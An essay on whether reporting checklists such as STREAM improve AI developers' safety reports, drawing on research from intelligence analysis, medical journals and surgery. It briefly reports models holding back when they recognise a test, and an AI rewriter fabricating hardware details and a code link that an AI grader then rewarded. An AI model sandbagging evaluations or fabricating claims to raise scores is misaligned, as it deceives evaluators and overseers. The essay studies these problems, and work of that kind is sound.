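When only one reviewer judges a report, nobody can tell how much the verdict depends on the reviewer. American intelligence agencies have had a similar problem for years. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, they adopted common standards for analysis, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, argue logically, and say when and why a judgment has changed. These requirements closely match the parts of an argument listed earlier. Officials also grade finished reports against the standards, which assumes that different graders would give similar marks.

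Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested that assumption in *Better Together*. Fifteen people used a scoring guide based on ICD 203 to rate the reasoning in 64 reports about invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had training and had practised applying the standards consistently, the reliability of any one person's ratings was poor. Averaging several people's ratings raised reliability to between good and excellent, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters.

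Averaging helps because one rater's quirks partly cancel another's. Reliability here means roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between reports, from 0 to 1. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

As an illustration, suppose a single rater has a reliability of 0.4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, three raters together would reach 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or 0.67, and fifteen would reach 6 ÷ 6.6, or 0.91. The formula assumes the raters work separately, so it doesn't apply to scores a group settles by discussion.

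The reports in that study were also far easier to assess than a 186-page risk report, much of which depends on specialist knowledge. Marcoci and colleagues expected real intelligence problems, too, to be harder than the ones they invented. Agreement between raters also doesn't prove good judgment, because three reviewers who share a blind spot about, say, the value of staff surveys will agree and all be wrong.

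METR's grades are probably less reliable than its individual objections. Sensible people can disagree about whether the leading title of Anthropic's survey was a minor or a significant issue, and METR doesn't report in its reviews how far its staff agreed on a grade. But METR also published the wording of the survey's lowest answer, so readers can check for themselves that "<50%" can't support "very low".

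## The argument that a checklist makes developers reason better

METR's assurance checklist led Anthropic to correct a doubtful claim, but only because METR needed the answer and pressed for details. A supporter of reporting standards might hope for more, namely that filling in a checklist makes a developer think better about how dangerous its model is. McCaslin and colleagues don't promise this. They say that STREAM will make reports clearer and help outsiders see what is missing. Someone who also expects better reasoning has to believe roughly the following:

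1. The items make writers consider matters they would otherwise have skipped.
2. Writers do so before the company has settled its conclusion and its release decision.
3. The people who fill in the items can change the analysis.
4. Competent readers check the answers.
5. Writers who expect a check become more self-critical, and not more defensive.
6. Attention to the listed items doesn't crowd out matters that the list omits.

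These premises are more plausible for some checklist items than for others. STREAM's criterion on test size requires the developer to report how many questions the model answered and, if it used only part of a longer test, how it chose that part. STREAM's falsification criterion requires a commitment, since the developer must say what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered them in advance. The argument is much stronger for the falsification criterion, though also easier to undermine.

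### What a list of steps did to analysts' attention

Intelligence agencies have long tried to improve reasoning with structured methods. One of the best known is the "analysis of competing hypotheses" (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with the rival hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if others have more evidence in their favour. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion would hold under different assumptions and lists future signs that would support or undermine it.

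Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A random half received half a day of training in ACH and then used it, while the rest worked as they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man came from, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. If the characteristics are independent, the right answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, which gives 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

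| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Covered all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are smaller because not every analyst in the control group wrote down enough to assess.)

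The first two rows are good evidence that a list of steps makes people consider things they would have skipped. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that, among the same 50 analysts, those who used ACH were also much better at rating how useful each piece of evidence was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group.

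But the extra attention didn't lead to better answers. About a third of each group picked the right tribe. Analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points in the ACH group and 21 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few analysts, a real benefit could also have gone unnoticed. The 95% interval for the difference in the share who picked the right tribe runs from about 24 points worse with ACH to 29 points better.

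Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed ACH's strange rule of ignoring favourable evidence, so a supporter of checklists can't blame the results entirely on that rule, which STREAM doesn't share. The others also counted supporting evidence, as most of the control group did. It seems more likely that the analysts noticed the right things but didn't know how to combine them. STREAM offers even less help with this, because it leaves developers to decide entirely for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

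Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether a gang member or a street artist had made the graffiti in six cases, based on vague statements such as "likely" and informants of mixed reliability. People who used ACH were no more consistent in their judgments than people who used no method. The participants came from an online panel and were not professional analysts, and the cases had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the earlier one to an artificial puzzle with exact percentages.

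AI developers rarely overlook the number of questions in an evaluation, but the criterion might help a team that used 30 questions out of 100 without ever asking whether those 30 were unusually hard. There is more to gain from requiring falsification conditions, since none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored contained a concrete one. However, results from the last step of ACH suggest some caution. Eighteen of the 25 trained analysts listed future signs to watch for, 68 in all, but only 19 of these would have counted against their conclusion, while 22 would have supported it and 27 could have gone either way. Analysts using ACH are invited to list signs both for and against their conclusion, whereas only results that would have changed the conclusion meet the STREAM criterion, which makes the question harder to sidestep.

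A company could test the premise with little effort by having the writers list everything they plan to discuss before they open the checklist, then comparing that list with the finished report.

#### What the list left out

The tribe experiment is much less favourable to the sixth premise, that listed items don't crowd out unlisted ones. No step of ACH mentions the sizes of the tribes, although anyone guessing where a randomly chosen man comes from needs to know them. Thirteen of the 25 untrained analysts used this information, but only three of the ACH users did.

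Omitting this single item can reverse the answer. Based on the experiment's figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would have put Acanda first at 36%, ahead of Conda at 33%. Acanda is the least likely of the four once its size, 5% of the population, is included. Few analysts worked so exactly, so this doesn't explain their mistakes.

A missing item can be added to the next version of a checklist, but only after someone notices the gap, and every addition makes the list longer. For example, STREAM has no criterion about whether a model recognised that it was taking a test and held back, even though METR has raised this possibility about safety tests.

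Stating the number of questions takes seconds, but it is one of about 20 factual criteria, many of which apply separately to each test. A team with a few days left could easily spend them all on such details. The falsification criterion is less likely to have this effect, because a writer who asks "what would prove us wrong?" may think of things that nobody listed. But the criterion can also narrow attention. In STREAM's model answer, the company raises its risk level if three of five conditions hold. Staff could approve a model that met only two but did something alarming that nobody had foreseen. McCaslin and colleagues let developers depart from their registered conditions if they say so openly, which is a sensible safeguard as long as someone feels free to use it.

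To test whether crowding out happens in practice, researchers could give two groups of safety staff the same test records, which contain one serious flaw that no checklist criterion covers. Only one group would use the checklist. If that group missed the flaw more often, the checklist would be doing some harm.

### When writers answer, and what they can change

In STREAM's example of a good timetable, all the tests are finished by 23 December, the evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January and makes a recommendation, and the company releases the model on 25 January. The team's checklist answers can influence the recommendation only if the team writes them before 15 January. STREAM has a criterion for how long the team had to consider the results, but none for when anyone filled in the checklist. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some past releases left only hours or days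 for the whole process.

Developers do know the checklist's questions in advance, though. A team that had to admit in its last report that its test had only 40 questions may plan a larger one next time, long before anyone starts writing. This is probably the best defence of the second premise, and it works well for facts such as the number of test questions. That number is the same whenever the team writes it down, and knowing that it will be published could improve the next test.

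The date matters far more for a falsification condition, because a team that has already seen the results knows which answer is convenient and can set the threshold so that its model stays below it. Version histories would show whether teams write their conditions early enough, since a company could compare the date of each answer's first draft with the date of the release decision.

The third premise is that the people who fill in the checklist have the power to act on their answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test. This saves time and probably makes the answers more accurate, but it can leave the answers to people who don't make the decisions. An outside tester who realises that 48 questions are too few may have no budget to write more.

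Anyone with the records can supply the number of questions, but only the people who reach a conclusion can honestly give its falsification condition, meaning what would have changed the conclusion. Requiring the head of safety to write this answer makes the right person think. If a junior colleague makes up a plausible answer the night before publication, the head of safety may never see it. A useful measure would be how often an answer leads a company to rerun a test or revise a conclusion. Anthropic's staff revised parts of a report after METR questioned their answer about training, so this can happen, at least when someone outside the company is pressing for it.

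### Whether anyone competent checks

Reed and colleagues argue in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. METR's reviews support this, since its staff found faults that Anthropic had missed or let stand. But METR is one organisation, and 28 criteria across many tests and several developers add up to thousands of answers a year.

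Reviewers can miss errors even when they have enough time. Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that peer reviewers can do so because they all think alike or because powerful people have intimidated them. Shared blind spots are easy to imagine in AI safety, where evaluators are few, know one another, and often start from the same assumptions.

Readers can influence a developer without checking every answer. Suppose 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test, and Heron's developer has answered three of them badly. A reader who examines five answers at random has a 60% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A developer that doesn't know which five the reader will choose has a reason to take care over all 20. This only works if the reader can recognise a bad answer, which depends on the criterion.

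Anyone can look up how many questions a public benchmark contains, but outsiders have to trust the developer's number for a private one. In either case, they can compare a falsification condition with the published results, because the report contains both. Judging whether the condition was strict enough takes expertise, and a shortage of good readers would do the most harm here. A developer could test its reviewers by putting a few deliberate errors in a confidential draft and counting how many they report.

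### Self-criticism or defence

People who expect to justify themselves don't always think harder. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces errors in judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. Philip Tetlock later told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

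One of the experiments behind this view shows how easily the effect can reverse. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts before stating their positions, and the other half afterwards.

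Raters scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw the death penalty only as barbaric got a 1, and someone who felt torn between punishing terrible crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3. The average scores were:

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
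| Person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Writing for an audience whose views they didn't know led people to consider more sides of an issue if they hadn't yet taken a position, and fewer if they had. Taking a position in private had no such effect, so the combination of a commitment and an audience made people defensive. People who knew their audience's politics and hadn't yet taken a position tended to shift their views towards that audience's.

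These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and a complex opinion about the death penalty isn't necessarily a better one. Everyone in the experiment also knew about the audience before taking a position, so participants differed in when they wrote down their thoughts. In an earlier study by Tetlock, summarised in Psych Safety's *Accountability*, people saw evidence from a murder trial. Those who learned beforehand that they would have to justify themselves were less attached to their first impressions, but learning this afterwards did not help.

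An AI company close to a release is in a poor position by these standards. It has often already announced its plans, and it knows what much of its audience thinks. Campaigners want more caution, and investors want a product. Tetlock and colleagues describe a study in which managers who had insecure jobs and answered to a sceptical board put more resources into a failing policy. Beck, drawing on Tetlock's work, notes that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may also assert their views more strongly or stop engaging. Some developers probably see their harshest critics that way.

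Laboratory studies may even make accountability look more helpful than it is. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Tetlock himself warned Beck that the laboratory is very different from the world, where people answer to several audiences at once and are skilled at managing impressions.

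The best reply is that a developer can arrange conditions close to those in which accountability helped. In STREAM's model answer, the company gives its falsification conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing, when it has no result to defend. The institutes are well informed, and the company may not know how strict they will be.

#### Answering for the process or the outcome

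What people are accountable for also matters. Under process accountability, they must defend how they reached a judgment, and under outcome accountability, they face consequences for whether it proved right. Tetlock and Mellers see dangers in both. Outcome accountability can punish bad luck and reward manipulation. When Heinz, the food company, paid managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Process accountability can become a ritual in which staff work at looking rigorous. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, described earlier research on which works better as scant and inconclusive.

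Catastrophes are too rare for holding developers accountable for outcomes to work well, so checklists mostly concern process. Often a developer only has to report a fact, such as the number of questions in an evaluation, whereas a scientist defending her method to informed colleagues must explain why she trusts it. A developer that expects the number to be checked may report it more accurately, but reporting it gives the developer little reason to be self-critical or defensive.

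A falsification condition leaves developers a lot of room either to reason better or to defend themselves. Writing it before they see the results encourages them to imagine being wrong, but afterwards they may be tempted to choose a threshold that their model could never have reached. Researchers could check for this by collecting conditions from many reports and measuring how far each threshold lies above the model's score. If the gap is consistently larger when developers wrote the condition after seeing the results, they are probably defending themselves.

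### Correction by readers

A checklist can improve reasoning by changing how the writer thinks, or by giving readers what they need to correct the writer. Most of the six premises concern the writer's thinking. Correction by readers requires only that the report disclose enough, that a competent person read it, and that the developer be willing to act on a good objection. It can work even if the writer is hurried, defensive and convinced that the report is perfect.

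The tribe experiment is a useful parallel because Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers after the analysts had finished. The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to far more. If an analyst's answers added up to 120%, for example, the researchers took five points off each. This correction alone cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, which is 61% below the original error. Both gains came from simple arithmetic on the written answers. ACH, which was meant to change how the analysts thought, had produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

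Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks. Averaging smooths out extremes, so it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging also helped put the tribes in the right order, which it couldn't do for random answers. Safety reports have no equivalent of a total that must equal 100%, so their readers need judgment as well as arithmetic. The researchers could correct the analysts only because the analysts had written down exact probabilities, and that point does apply to safety reports.

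This makes factual criteria more valuable than their small effect on writers would suggest. A reader who knows that Heron answered 48 questions can work out a margin of error, even if the developer never thought about one. Reader correction has a serious weakness, though, which is its timing. An objection raised after the release can improve the next report but can't undo the decision to release, and a company that has already launched its product has strong reasons to defend that decision. Reviewers who see a draft, as METR and SecureBio sometimes do, have a much better chance of changing something that matters.

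Even a bad falsification condition is useful to such a reader. If Heron's developer writes, late and defensively, that only a score of 95% would have changed its mind, it has probably learned nothing from the exercise. But a virologist can point out that human experts scored 40% on the same quiz, and ask why a model would have to score more than twice as high before anyone worried.

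## What trials of checklists in medicine and science found

Medical journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s, and researchers have tested whether they work. Some studies measured reporting, meaning whether a paper gave the details listed on the checklist. Others measured conduct, meaning what scientists or surgeons did, or results, such as how many patients died. A checklist can improve reporting without changing conduct or results, so better reporting alone doesn't show that either improved.

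### Journals that endorse a checklist

CONSORT is a list of what a paper on a randomised clinical trial should contain. Researchers and medical editors published it in 1996 and revised it in 2001 and 2010. One of the 22 items in the 2001 version is allocation concealment, or how the researchers kept the people enrolling patients from knowing which treatment came next. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo might hold back someone very ill, and the two groups would then no longer be comparable.

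*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review measured reporting only. Twenty-nine of the evaluations allowed a comparison between journals that endorsed CONSORT and journals that didn't. Papers in the endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. These papers were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61) and about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers chose the number of patients.

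Differences between journals could produce the result of 25 out of 27 even if endorsing CONSORT had no effect. A journal with careful editors will tend to publish papers that are more complete on almost every measure, and it may also be more likely to endorse CONSORT. The review can't rule this out because none of the evaluations randomised anything. Three of the review's authors disclose that they also lead the CONSORT group.

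The reviewers counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist in its instructions to authors, and they couldn't find out which journals checked that authors had followed it. A firm requirement might therefore have a larger effect than these figures suggest. Endorsement might also have no effect, if better journals are simply more likely to endorse the checklist.

### Two checklists for laboratory research

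A randomised trial can separate the effect of a checklist from the quality of the journal. Hair, Macleod and colleagues ran one at PLOS ONE, a large online journal, and reported it in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019). Between March and June 2015, the journal randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. It told authors in one group that they had to complete a checklist for ARRIVE, the 2010 guidelines for reporting animal experiments, and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. It handled the other group as usual.

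The journal eventually accepted 672 of the papers, and trained assessors scored them without knowing which group each came from. This trial also measured reporting. No paper in either group met all 38 parts of the guidelines. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant parts with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only one part improved significantly, the description of how the animals were kept, such as their food, water and lighting. With the checklist, 74% of papers met this part, compared with 52% without it. The checklist also added three days to the typical paper's time in the editorial office.

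The Nature journals had introduced their own compulsory checklist for the life sciences in May 2013, and it appears to have done much better. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 219 of their articles from before the change with 224 from after it, along with 436 articles on similar topics from other publishers. It concentrated on four items that help readers judge whether an experiment was biased:

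- randomisation, or whether chance decided which animals got which treatment
- blinding, or whether the people assessing the animals knew which treatment each had received
- whether the researchers had calculated how many animals they needed
- whether they had left any animals out of the analysis

Before the change, none of 203 Nature articles on animal experiments reported all four. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16%) did. Among articles from other publishers, one of 164 did before the change and one of 189 did after.

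#### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies came from the same centre at the University of Edinburgh and used similar methods of scoring, so the explanation probably lies elsewhere.

| | PLOS ONE trial | Nature study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random groups | Before and after, with matched articles from other publishers |
| When authors filled in the checklist | On submission | During revision |
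| Main measure | All 38 parts of ARRIVE | Four key items |
| Papers that met the main measure | 0 of 340 without the checklist, 0 of 332 with it | 0 of 203 before, 31 of 189 after |
| Papers that reported all four key items | 5 of 340 without, 3 of 332 with | 0 of 203 before, 31 of 189 after |
| Papers that said whether they had randomised | 29% without, 42% with | 10% before, 68% after |

The choice of items explains part of the difference. Meeting all 38 parts of ARRIVE is hard. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each part, independently of the others, would have only a 14% chance (0.95³⁸) of meeting them all. The main measure in the PLOS ONE trial could therefore have missed a real improvement. But the gap remains on the four items that both studies counted, although they defined some of them slightly differently.

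Reporting of randomisation at PLOS ONE seems to have improved. A rough calculation gives a 95% interval of 5 to 20 percentage points for the gain. Hair and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it formally, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The gain is also much smaller than the 58 points at the Nature journals.

Differences in enforcement probably explain more. PLOS ONE never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. It sent papers on to the next stage even when authors had ignored two requests for the checklist, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had none. At the Nature journals, staff worked with authors to complete the checklist during revision, when the journal was already seriously considering the paper and authors had a strong reason to do what the editor wanted.

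But the Nature study wasn't randomised, and the journals changed other things too. According to *Two Years Later*, a 2014 article on how journals used ARRIVE, the Nature journals removed the length limits on their methods sections. Some authors may have left out details earlier because they had no room. Editors and peer reviewers may also have become more interested in good reporting at the same time. The study can show that the changes together worked better than other publishers' practices, but not how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

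Other evidence suggests that instructions achieve little when nobody enforces them. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* describes an audit of 580 papers in the Journal of Neurophysiology after its publisher tightened its instructions to authors. Sixty per cent still used the wrong measure of variability, and 40% didn't define a threshold for statistical significance. The Nature study cites research on CONSORT in which the submitted checklist matched the published paper in only one case out of six.

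#### Admitting that nobody did the work

The Nature study counted an item as reported even if the authors said they had *not* taken the precaution, and this was the usual way to comply. After the change, 42 articles reported blinding and another 73 reported that there had been none. Only 27 reported a calculation of the number of animals needed, while 90 mentioned the subject without a calculation having been done.

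These admissions are useful because a reader who knows that an experiment wasn't blinded can trust it less. The experiments may also have improved a little, since the share of articles that reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. But some of those scientists may have been blinding their experiments all along and only now mentioned it. A study of published articles measures only what scientists report, so it can't establish how much their conduct changed.

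Some gaps in reporting have persisted despite these gains. The share of *Nature* articles that gave the sex of the animals rose from 36% to 52%, but the increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of items tested. *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, a study of what *Nature* published in 2025, found that authors still didn't report sex consistently, although the journal requires a form that covers it.

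STREAM also gives developers credit for disclosing what they didn't do. If the Nature result carries over, many developers that adopt STREAM will improve their scores mainly through such disclosures.

### What editors did when someone complained

Journals can reject papers that break their rules. The COMPare project tested whether they use this power to enforce a key CONSORT requirement, that authors report the outcomes they chose before the trial began and declare any changes.

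Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Without the rule, the researchers could choose to feature that outcome after seeing the results, making a useless drug look effective.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. The team compared each paper with the plan made before the trial, using a public protocol if there was one and the trial's public registry entry if not. They therefore measured reporting against a dated plan, not only against a list of items.

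Papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which were meant to decide whether a treatment worked, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. Each paper also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes not labelled as new. Goldacre and colleagues found something to correct in 58 of the 67 trials (87%).

That last figure overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a correction, and the team didn't judge whether an omission changed a paper's conclusion. Only 13 trials, or 19%, left out a planned primary outcome altogether, though that is still a lot for five of the most prestigious journals in medicine.

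The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 out of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* received a total of seven letters and published them all online.

The editors' replies show how differently people can understand a standard they appear to share. *NEJM*'s editors wrote that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They suggested that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol themselves, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were mainly a matter for the people who run it. Editors at both journals said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome,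 although the papers they published included several unplanned ones.

The *Annals* editors had a better argument, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already lets authors change an outcome if they report the change. The editors also had some reason to distrust registries. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period in two registries and a protocol.

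A journal's willingness to print criticism was also a poor predictor of how well it reported trials. NEJM published none of the letters, yet its papers correctly reported 27 of 28 planned primary outcomes, the best record of the five journals. Protocols dated before the trial began were public for 19 of its 22 trials, but for none of those in *Annals* or the *BMJ*. The samples are small, but they suggest that a journal can have good practices and still react badly when an outsider finds a fault.

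### Trials before and after registration

If researchers can no longer choose their primary outcome after seeing the data, fewer useless treatments should appear to work. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for this effect in the results, rather than the reporting, of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

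All 25 of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database where researchers must name their primary outcome. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to feature those measures instead, about half of the later trials could have been reported as successes, close to the 57% of earlier ones that were. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because it suggests how the earlier successes might have come about.

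Kaplan and Irvin say that their comparison can't show that registration caused the change. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to add benefit, and the institute had become much more closely involved in designing and running its trials. Tougher comparisons don't explain the change, since the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. A loss of industry support doesn't explain it either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

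Their tables also show that 12 of the 25 "registered" trials had started by 1996. Congress didn't pass the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov until 1997, so these trials can't have been registered before they began. All 12 found no benefit on the primary outcome. Registering partway through may explain this, since researchers who name an outcome before they see the results can't choose the most favorable one afterwards. But these trials may already have had strict internal plans, or their treatments may not have worked.

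All the trials after 2000 in this sample were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to be chance, and pre-specification plausibly caused part of it, but it would be a mistake to credit registration with the whole drop.

### Surgical checklists

Surgical teams use checklists for what they do rather than what they write. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that antibiotics were given in time, and that no sponge is missing.

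Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who received all six safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

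Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. Ontario's policy of universal adoption let researchers study the checklist's effects in ordinary hospitals. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each one started using a checklist. It covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after, according to Fierce Healthcare's *surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*.

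The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the death rate was 0.71% before the checklist and didn't change significantly. The study included so many operations that it would almost certainly have detected an effect like the one in 2009. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in 2009, there would have been about 350 fewer in the three months after adoption. The study might not have detected a fall in deaths of less than a tenth.

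#### Explanations for the difference

The two groups of hospitals introduced the checklist very differently. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short, trained the staff and visited every site. Each hospital used the checklist in at most four operating rooms, whereas Ontario's hospitals adopted it across the whole province. According to Patient Safety Solutions, people have argued since the first study about whether the checklist or the change in culture around it saved lives.

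Staff in Ontario may also have ticked the boxes without doing the work. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, doubted this in an editorial published with the study. His doubts seem reasonable, since even in the 2009 study, with its training and outside attention, 43% of patients still missed at least one of the six safety steps after hospitals began using the checklist.

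Ontario also had less room to improve. Its death rate before it introduced the checklist was already lower than the rate in the 2009 hospitals after they introduced it. In the four richer hospitals in that study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But complications there fell significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, so checklists can apparently still help good hospitals. Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, which may omit problems that a trained observer would catch.

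The 2009 study's estimate of the benefit may also be too high. It had no comparison group, so any other improvement in those eight hospitals that year would have counted in the checklist's favour, and it rested on fewer than 100 deaths in total. The Ontario study had no comparison group either, but it included every kind of acute hospital and far more patients. It is therefore the better guide for a government that wants to know what happens when it orders everyone to use a checklist. The 2009 study is more useful for estimating what a well-supported project can achieve, though it probably overstates the benefit even then.

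### The NeurIPS checklist and an AI assistant

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper they submit. They must answer 15 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. The questions cover the paper's limitations, margins of error, computing power and possible harms to society, among other things. The conference tells reviewers not to penalize authors for being honest about limitations, but it warns authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to whether an experiment can be reproduced.

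In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors a GPT-4-based assistant that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Before the 2024 deadline, authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it, some more than once. The assistant recommended improvements on at least eight of the 15 questions for every paper.

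Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% said it was useful, and the same share said they would change something. The surveys measured opinions and had no control group. In describing their planned changes, 14 authors said they would write better justifications for their checklist answers, while six said they would add details about their experiments, data or computing power. Of the 40 papers that authors submitted twice, 39 had new justifications the second time. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before.

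Authors may have written longer justifications because they were thinking more carefully, or because they had learned what raised their scores. To test how much the justifications alone could raise scores, the researchers had another AI model rewrite them for all 234 submissions, with three attempts at each and the assistant's feedback to guide it. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, although the papers had not changed.

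Some of the new justifications were false. The rewriting model described computer hardware that wasn't in the paper and made up a web address for code that didn't exist. The assistant had the full text of each paper and still gave these answers top marks. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would probably catch many such fabrications, but a developer could also use today's models to write more convincing ones.

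### What carries over to AI safety reports

The PLOS ONE trial is probably the closest parallel to a voluntary standard such as STREAM. In both cases, authors are asked for a set of details but can publish without them. The only item that clearly improved in the trial was the description of food, water and lighting, which authors could easily supply. AI developers would probably respond similarly, adding the number of questions and the model version long before a falsification condition.

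The Nature result depended on editors, and AI developers publish their reports without them. METR comes closest to that role when it reviews a draft and Anthropic revises the text, but METR can't block publication. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, so it could push for better reports as the Nature editors did, if it is willing to send a report back. The COMPare letters suggest that power alone isn't enough, because editors who could have insisted on CONSORT often chose not to.

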